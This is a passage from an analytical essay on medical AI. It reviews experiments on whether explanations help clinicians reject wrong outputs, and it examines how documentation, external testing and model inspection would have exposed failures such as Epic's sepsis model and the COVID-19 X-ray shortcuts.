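If Holm's reply to Rudin is right, a simplified account of the sepsis alert could help a doctor understand it, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand gases. But physicists can rely on the gas law because they know when it fails, for instance at very high pressure. A doctor looking at 17 points for lactate has no such guide, and can't tell from the display whether removing the lactate would bring the risk down to 23% or to 16%. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks it is too early to assume that they won't. Someone still has to test each method on each kind of model before a doctor can depend on its explanations.

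Cinà and colleagues answer the evidence that explanations are unreliable by saying that every technology sometimes fails. Researchers often misuse p-values, for example, but nobody concludes that they should give up significance tests. Cinà and colleagues recommend training users and choosing a simple, transparent model wherever possible. They also describe uses for explanations away from the bedside. For instance, people planning a trial of an AI system could use explanations to decide which patient characteristics to balance between the groups.

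Babic and colleagues similarly concede that researchers may use several approximations of a model to form hypotheses and improve it, though they oppose rules that would require an explanation before a device can go on sale. For example, an engineer might notice that many heat maps are bright in a corner of the X-ray where one hospital prints a label. She can then cover the label on a thousand images and count how many outputs change, so she doesn't have to trust the maps. A doctor on the ward has only one map and usually can't run that experiment.

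Explanations alone are not enough even for auditors. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the maps changed when the models moved to new hospitals, and an automatic monitor could detect the change. But the direction of the change varied with the finding and the model, and the change did not show whether the outputs had become less reliable. When the researchers used correct diagnoses from a new hospital to recalibrate their error detector, the maps helped it find some cases the models had missed, but not cases they had wrongly flagged. They conclude that a hospital with such diagnoses should use them to adjust the model's thresholds instead. At the second American hospital, one model caught fewer than 1% of the patients with fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% where it was trained. It still tended to give those patients higher scores than others, so a lower threshold would have caught more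 of them.

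## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs

Even if a heat map doesn't separate correct flags from wrong ones when scored by computer, it might still prompt a doctor to look again. To test this, researchers need outputs they know to be wrong, mixed with correct ones. They can show some clinicians the outputs alone and others the same outputs with explanations. If the explanations help, the clinicians who see them will reject more of the wrong outputs and still accept the correct ones.

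### Biased predictions about respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such a test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs were suddenly failing. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

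Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to judge two patients without AI, then six more with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model with a systematic bias. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see an image-based explanation with each prediction. The table adds each reported change in accuracy to the accuracy without AI.

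| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations may have had no effect, or they may have undone more than half of the damage. They almost certainly didn't undo all of it, because even at the favourable end of the interval in the last row, clinicians did 4.9 points worse than with no AI.

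This counts against the argument that explanations protect patients. Amann and colleagues expected explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, and Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians errors of that kind.

A biased prediction also did much more harm than a sound one did good. Without explanations, it would take about four sound predictions to offset one biased prediction (11.3 / 2.9). With explanations, it would take about two (9.1 / 4.4). The intervals are too wide for a hospital to rely on that difference as a reason to buy explanations.

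The trial gives no reason to hide explanations either, since clinicians were slightly more accurate with explanations under both models. Clinicians who saw only the output also followed the biased model, so leaving out the explanation did not make them more careful.

### Doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied a decision with no known right answer. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each saw 16 cases of sepsis on a computer and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases showed only the patient's data. The rest also showed what other doctors had prescribed, a dose from a system called the AI Clinician, or that dose with a display of the inputs that had most influenced it.

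Without an explanation, the AI Clinician's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed unaided, compared with 85 with an explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount either way. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with an explanation and 79 on one without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On average, the explanation didn't change how closely doctors followed the AI's suggestions. It could still have made them follow some suggestions more closely and others less, but Nagendran and colleagues had no correct dose to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether any such changes were improvements.

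The doctors also rated how useful the explanations had been. Their ratings averaged about two out of five and did not correlate with how closely each doctor followed the explained suggestions. This weakens the case for designing explanations around what clinicians say they want, because a doctor's opinion of an explanation may not show whether it influences what she prescribes.

Several doctors complained that the inputs in the display made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. An AI system may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors don't recognise, but an explanation based on those patterns will look implausible to them. A doctor who rejects advice whenever its explanation looks implausible would lose some of the system's best advice along with its worst.

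Some earlier experiments included advice that was known to be bad. Nagendran and colleagues describe one on a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not help clinicians reject recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor. In another, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Schlör (2022) reports in *Towards Responsible Medical Diagnostics Recommendation Systems* that Clement, Ren and Curley studied clinical experts in 2021 and found that transparency made poor recommendations more acceptable.

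### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

The most encouraging results come from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that tells melanomas from nevi, or ordinary moles, and explains each diagnosis in dermatological terms, which were intended to be easier to interpret than heat maps. Its explanations closely matched dermatologists' own. Compared with conventional AI, it increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

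A later experiment also found a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and nevi. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher with AI that explained its diagnoses than with AI that did not. If half of the lesions were melanomas, that would be about one more correct diagnosis in every 36.

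An average like this doesn't show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong outputs. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each row of the table shows a different way to produce the same 2.8-point gain.

| Change in accuracy when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 |
| +3.5 | 0 | 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.8 |
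| +6 | −10 | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 |

Supporters of explanations hope for the result in the first row. In the last row, the explanation makes dermatologists follow the AI more often whether its output is right or wrong, which leaves patients worse off when the AI misjudges their lesions.

The eye-tracking results fit the hopeful reading slightly better. Dermatologists' eyes paused on the screen more often when they disagreed with the AI and when a lesion was complex. They were at least working harder on those cases, but people also look longer at things that confuse them.

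### Right and wrong outputs counted separately

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported results separately for right and wrong outputs. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 skin images as melanoma or nevus. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points.

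| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations make people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging it. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, but Xu and colleagues found that written explanations led to a significantly larger loss than the prediction alone.

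Written explanations still produced the highest accuracy overall, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. They therefore improve average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time:

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58

The invented sepsis alert's flags are correct 59% of the time. If written explanations affected the alert's users in the same way, the hospital would gain almost nothing from them. But doctors may react differently from the general public, which Xu and colleagues also tested.

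In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in a photograph of a patient's skin, which is very difficult without a history or an examination. The physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time on their own and about 33% of the time with AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

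However, accuracy can't fall far in a group that is right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has followed a wrong output, but her accuracy doesn't change. The result therefore doesn't show whether physicians recognized the AI's mistakes or copied them.

Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. They called a participant "deferential" if all of her correct answers came from cases in which the AI was right, and a larger share of the students than of the physicians fell into this group. But someone who knows little dermatology will rarely find the right answer when the AI is wrong, even if she distrusts it. The measure therefore partly reflects how much people know, which may also be why deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

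The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Zewe reported in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. In the preprint, physicians' accuracy rose most with the prediction alone and least with written explanations. The gap was 8.1 points, but its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation. Averaged over all cases, no type of explanation was clearly better than another, and Xu and colleagues note that Chanda and colleagues had found the same.

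Explanations had a clearer effect on the physicians' confidence. It rose significantly when they saw heat maps or written explanations, but not when they saw only the prediction, even though accuracy was highest with the prediction alone. Written explanations also made confidence match accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. This could matter in a clinic, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a biopsy.

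Heat maps gave neurosurgeons little help in an experiment that the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts among the most reliable. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant and may have come from seeing the scans a third time. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, and some of those measured only understanding, trust or satisfaction.

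Alattal and colleagues report a pilot study in which explanations of single outputs increased clinicians' trust and accuracy overall, but they also worried about over-reliance. Together, the experiments suggest that adding an explanation to a prediction raises specialists' average accuracy by zero to three percentage points. None of them clearly shows clinicians becoming better at rejecting wrong outputs, and the argument that explanations protect against harm depends on that improvement.

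### The cost of checking

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason why some explanations reduce over-reliance and many don't. As Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarise the finding, an explanation helps when it makes checking an output easier than accepting it blindly. People who follow a wrong output may be able to spot the mistake but think that looking for it isn't worth the effort.

The idea can be put as a simple comparison. A doctor has reason to check an output if:

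chance that it is wrong × chance that the check reveals this × harm avoided > cost of checking

About 41% of the sepsis alert's flags are wrong. Suppose that catching a wrong one saves 20 minutes of staff time on unnecessary tests and treatment, and that only staff time counts. A full chart review takes ten minutes and reveals half of the wrong flags. The expected saving is 0.41 × 0.5 × 20, or about four minutes, which is less than the review takes, so a busy doctor won't do it. If an explanation instead points to a single lactate result, the doctor can check in one minute whether the sample was handled properly. Even if this reveals only one wrong flag in five, the expected saving is 0.41 × 0.2 × 20, or about 1.6 minutes, so the check is worth making.

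A heat map on a chest X-ray does little to reduce the work of checking the AI's output, because the doctor still has to read the highlighted area, which she would have looked at anyway. The display in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, because a doctor could confirm that a patient's blood pressure was low but had no quick way to check whether it should have affected the recommended dose so much.

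Dermatologists can more easily check an explanation that uses their own terms. If the system reports an irregular border, they can look at the border. The graph that Norwegian clinicians used with infants worked similarly, since they could use it to find a few seconds of video to replay.

Whether an explanation is easy to check also depends on who reads it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the AI misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A dermatologist could judge whether that asymmetry was clinically significant. Someone without training would see that the mole was a little uneven and take this as confirmation, so the explanation would make the wrong diagnosis more believable without helping them check it.

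This account fits the pattern across the experiments, but none of them measured how much time or effort checking took clinicians, so for medicine it remains a plausible hypothesis. Explanations also draw attention to the inputs the model used, and checking those inputs won't reveal an error caused by something the model never received. A doctor could confirm each value behind a low sepsis score and still not remember that the patient takes beta blockers.

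Designers can also make people think before they accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos did this in 2021, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that such designs reduce over-reliance but make a system less pleasant to use. A common version asks doctors for their own diagnosis first. In Xu and colleagues' study, showing the AI's suggestion first tended to increase the share of deferential participants, by 19 percentage points among physicians with written explanations. The order made no clear difference to anyone's final accuracy, though.

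### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

An explanation that makes doctors more willing to follow an AI system is dangerous only if they already follow it too readily. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) found that many don't follow it enough. The paper combined results from six diagnostic settings and more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and three kinds of endoscopy images. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI that was about 80% accurate in most settings, and then made a final decision.

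When the AI's advice contradicted their first answer, clinicians changed their minds only 28% of the time. They kept their answer about five times out of six when it was right and the advice was wrong, and about two times out of three when it was wrong and the advice was right. (The paper's text and table give slightly different pooled figures, but both give roughly these proportions.) The difference shows that clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still rejected most of the AI's corrections.

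Cabitza and colleagues also score each setting for appropriate reliance. The pooled score was 28%, which they class as poor. The score is stricter than its name suggests, because when the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as a success only if the clinician becomes more confident after seeing the advice. If a radiologist was already certain of the right answer, the case does not count as a success. The rate at which clinicians rejected correct advice is therefore better evidence of under-reliance than the score.

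Under-reliance varied widely. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans changed their minds in only 13% of disagreements with the AI, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays changed their minds in 44%, and their accuracy rose by about nine points, even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average. The second result may be a fluke, since it comes from seven readers and 12 X-rays, but it suggests that doctors can learn from a less accurate system if it makes different mistakes from theirs.

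Clinicians sometimes have good reason to keep their first answer. A specialist who is right more often than the AI should usually keep their own answer when the two disagree, and clinicians in a short experiment have little chance to learn how good the AI is. Still, average accuracy rose by only 2 to 3.5 points across the six settings, which left much of the possible benefit unused. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about radiology in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

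These findings seem to contradict those of Jabbour and colleagues, whose clinicians became 11 percentage points less accurate by following a biased model. One likely reason is that Cabitza and colleagues' participants recorded a diagnosis before they saw the advice, and people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. The tasks and the participants' expertise also differed.

Cabitza and colleagues did not compare advice with and without explanations, so they can't say whether explanations would reduce under-reliance. But if explanations mainly make people more willing to agree, as the results from the general public suggest, the same display could improve the decisions of specialists who ignore good advice and worsen those of junior doctors who accept everything. A hospital would need to know which mistake its doctors make to predict the effect.

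### Poor explanations, brief exposure and written cases

Supporters of explanations can reply that researchers have mostly tested bad ones. Jabbour herself says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that much work remains to develop explanation tools clinicians can understand. Nagendran and colleagues concede that a list of important inputs is a rather thin explanation by the standards of cognitive science. The gain among dermatologists who saw explanations in their own terms also supports this reply.

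Other evidence gives less support to the view that explanations fail to help because they are poor. Dermatologists rated every explanation in Xu and colleagues' study for correctness and informativeness, and physicians benefited least from written explanations whether the ratings were high or low. The view also becomes impossible to refute if people call an explanation poor whenever it fails to help. Anyone who holds it should define a good explanation in advance and then test one.

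A more serious gap is that these experiments didn't test interpretable models. Jabbour, Nagendran, Xu and their colleagues added explanations to opaque models, so their results count against Holm's Explanation View more than against Rudin's proposal. The experiments don't show whether doctors would catch more errors with an interpretable model such as a points scale.

These studies are also weak because participants had only brief exposure to the AI. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw its predictions for six patients, and the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw 12 photographs. A doctor who used the sepsis alert for six months, and found out afterwards which patients had sepsis, might learn that flags driven mainly by breathing rate are often false, or she might stop reading the explanations. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large study in which dermatologists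 mostly ignored the explanations from the start.

A doctor reading a written case can't examine the patient. At the bedside, she can listen to the patient's chest and ask the nurse what has changed, so she has more ways to notice a wrong output, though often less time. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* partly closed this gap by using a physical simulation, and it included unsafe advice. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion, so its influence doesn't depend on the artificial setting of a questionnaire. The simulations in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* included a mannequin to examine and an experimenter playing the nurse.

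A trial that answered all three objections would run for months on real wards. The hospital would randomly assign doctors to see the alert's output alone, with an explanation, or with a sham explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* created sham explanations by shuffling the inputs and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If doctors do equally well with genuine and shuffled explanations, they can't be using the explanation's information about the patient. Another group could receive a warning about the patients for whom the alert does badly, such as those on beta blockers, so that the trial compares the two positions directly.

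The researchers would count how often doctors accepted correct flags and rejected false ones, and would report the two separately. Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that doctors reject 60% of false flags without an explanation, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. Each group would need about 1,470 false flags:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

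Since about 41% of the alert's flags are false, that means roughly 3,600 flags in each group, and more once the researchers allow for similarities between decisions by the same doctor. They can't reduce the number by planting false flags in real patients' records, but they can plant as many as they like in a simulation. A manufacturer that wanted to claim its explanations make an alert safer could therefore start with a simulation.

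## What training history and boundary conditions reveal about errors

Several medical AI systems have failed in ways that researchers later explained in detail. We can use these failures to test the view that clinicians can rely on a system's inputs, limits and training history, by asking whether a doctor who had read only the documentation could have foreseen each one.

### How prevalence changes an alert

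The effect of prevalence is the easiest to foresee from documentation. Suppose developers test an alert in an intensive care unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, and find a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A hospital then uses it on wards where 2% of patients have sepsis. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each setting if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | 20% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
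|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 240 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 14% |

A doctor who knows that a fifth of the test patients had sepsis, and that very few of her own patients have it, can predict this drop without seeing any of the processing. Seeing the processing wouldn't help her predict it, because the model does the same calculation for both groups of patients.

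In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change too. More than half of US hospitals use health records software from Epic, which also makes a sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of that model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. For each health system, the researchers chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of septic patients.

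| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's flags were correct. A MetroHealth doctor who combined Michigan's sensitivity and specificity with her own hospital's prevalence would have expected about 6% of flags to be correct, but 20% were. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth. So a doctor would have needed to know where the test patients developed sepsis, as well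 as how many had it.

The same score also meant different things in different places. With these thresholds, a score of 30 would have raised a flag at Michigan but not at MetroHealth. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so a doctor who changed jobs would have to relearn what counts as a high score. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the patients or conditions a model was trained with and those it is used with.

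### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, and about 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

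The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. In an editorial on the study, Habib (2021) gives a negative predictive value of 95%, which is the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis. The share among all patients was only slightly lower, at about 93%.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the model performed worse than that. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considers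 Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he does not call the company's analysis wrong.

A doctor who read that Epic had used 400,000 encounters would probably have felt reassured. If she had also known about the labels, and that the inputs included antibiotics, she could have suspected that the model was partly detecting her colleagues' suspicions. But she couldn't have worked out how much this inflated its accuracy. Estimates of the effect vary widely for the second version. When Wong and colleagues measured accuracy against the moment clinicians first seemed to suspect sepsis, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of the four health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same version at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. When they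 discarded scores from after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Seeing how Epic's sepsis model worked would have added little. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so anyone with the weights could have followed every score. But they could not have learned from the weights that the labels came from billing codes or that the model missed two-thirds of cases. The second version combined many decision trees, which made it harder to read, but Wong and colleagues found it more accurate than the first at all four health systems. Epic had also adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals train the model on their own patients, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the type of model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

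Independent tests of that version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Knowing this could have helped a doctor on a cancer ward, but researchers learned it only by comparing hospitals that already had the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a similar gap between the company's figures and outside results for Epic's other prediction tools.

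### Dates, limits and averages

The training dates of Epic's sepsis model gave doctors reason to expect problems during the pandemic, but not to predict whether it would raise too many alerts or too few. The training records for the first version ended in 2015, so they included nobody with COVID-19. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers dataset shift as a possible cause but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources. More than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been about patients who were very ill.

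A model's age alone is a poor guide to how much its performance has declined. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it missed about one more case than it would have in the earlier period and wrongly flagged about seven more of the 89 patients without sepsis. A hospital might want to retrain such a model, but a doctor who ignored it entirely because of its age would probably be overreacting.

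Some limits are much more precise. Epic's second version doesn't give reliable scores in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. If the 71-year-old's doctor were using that version and had no blood count after 40 minutes of care, she would know to disregard a low score. Wong and colleagues had to leave out between 10% and 30% of encounters with sepsis because of this limit. Epic found the problem by testing the model, and a doctor can apply the warning without knowing what causes the problem.

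Documentation is less useful when it pools results from very different patients. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and giving such people low scores is fairly easy. A doctor with a confused, feverish 71-year-old should use the lower figure. The overall AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. A label that gives an AUC without specifying the patients and the definition of sepsis could mislead even a careful reader.

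### COVID-19 models that relied on shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that AI could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they were detecting. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from one American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain.

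One clue to the reason was that heat maps were often bright over laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative images. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the networks' estimates changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed markers.

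The training history alone would have been reason enough for a doctor not to use the model. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, anything that distinguishes the sources also separates sick patients from healthy ones in the training data.

The documentation of a second set of images would have been more reassuring, because the set's positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain and the same research team had published both. Yet networks trained on this set also did badly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different periods, so a detailed record might have raised some doubt, but it would not have shown which differences the networks had used.

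Testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. Patient position differed between positive and negative X-rays in both sets, so it could help the networks even on outside images. DeGrave and colleagues examined how the networks used the images, and conclude from this that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Using a simpler model did not solve the problem, since a logistic regression on image features lost just as much accuracy at new hospitals.

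DeGrave and colleagues think no machine learning model should be used in patient care without such inspection. Their results are a good argument for requiring it of whoever approves a model, but not of a radiologist looking at a single patient's heat map.

Auditors can also search the training images themselves. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers built "detective" programs that each look for one non-medical feature. If a program can separate positive from negative X-rays by sharpness alone, a diagnostic model could do the same. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software for checking X-rays before training a model. Such checks require the images,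 not just a description of them, and each detective program can find only the type of shortcut it was designed to detect.

### A rule about asthma and a visit from a priest

The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective came from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project team wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program, trained on the same kind of data, produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

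*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the developers noticed an odd pattern and asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and explained how the care asthmatic patients received could have produced it.

Nobody had looked inside the neural networks. The team assumed the networks had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to correct it. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't know what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as lowering risk and recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy.

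Testing at other hospitals would probably not have revealed the problem, because the model would pass wherever doctors send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A general warning that the training patients had received treatment would not have pointed to asthma either.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model on records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. People could still read it as a set of graphs, one for each input or pair of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. It learned the same pattern about asthma, and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. A developer who removed only the asthma rule would have left the other two patterns in place.

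Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020), in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, used every charted event, laboratory result and fluid measurement for more than 21,000 patients, without selecting or cleaning the data, to predict who would die in hospital. With 48 hours of data, their model had an AUC of 0.85. Its ranking of inputs showed that a visit from a priest was highly predictive of death, as were instructions about resuscitation and a record that a next of kin would give consent.

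Predictions based on these events may well be correct, since people often call a priest when they expect someone to die. But the doctor would be learning from the score what she and her colleagues already believed. Abgrall and colleagues add that the model might become inaccurate if the pattern of religious visits changed. A doctor could have foreseen the general problem from a statement that the model used every charted event, but she would have been unlikely to identify priest visits as a predictor herself, because the model drew on 4,862 types of event.

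Deasy and colleagues suggest that clinicians could spot such items in the ranking and ignore them. However, ignoring the priest's visit doesn't remove it from the score. To remove it, a developer would have to retrain the model, which a doctor on the ward couldn't do. For another item, the ranking gave prominence to a note that a patient had no known drug allergies, and Deasy and colleagues could not say why.

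### What would have exposed each failure

| Failure | Documentation | Testing on other patients | Inspection of the processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer correct alerts where sepsis is rare | Yes, if it gives the prevalence and other conditions are similar | Yes | No |
| Epic's first model misses most cases | Reason for doubt, but not the size of the problem | Yes | Adds little to a list of inputs |
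| Too many sepsis alerts during the pandemic | Reason for doubt, from the training dates | Only with patients from 2020 | No |
| X-ray models rely on markers and positioning | Yes for the mixed sources, less clearly for the Spanish images | In part | Yes |
| Asthma appears protective | Only a general warning about treatment | Probably not | Yes, in a readable model trained on similar data |
| A priest's visit predicts death | Only a general warning about charted events | Only if visiting or recording habits differ | Yes |

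The documentation contained some warning in every case, so the limited-visibility position is a fairly good guide to when a doctor should be cautious. It is a worse guide to how cautious she should be, and about which patients. A hospital can usually find out how large the problem is by testing the model on its own patients.

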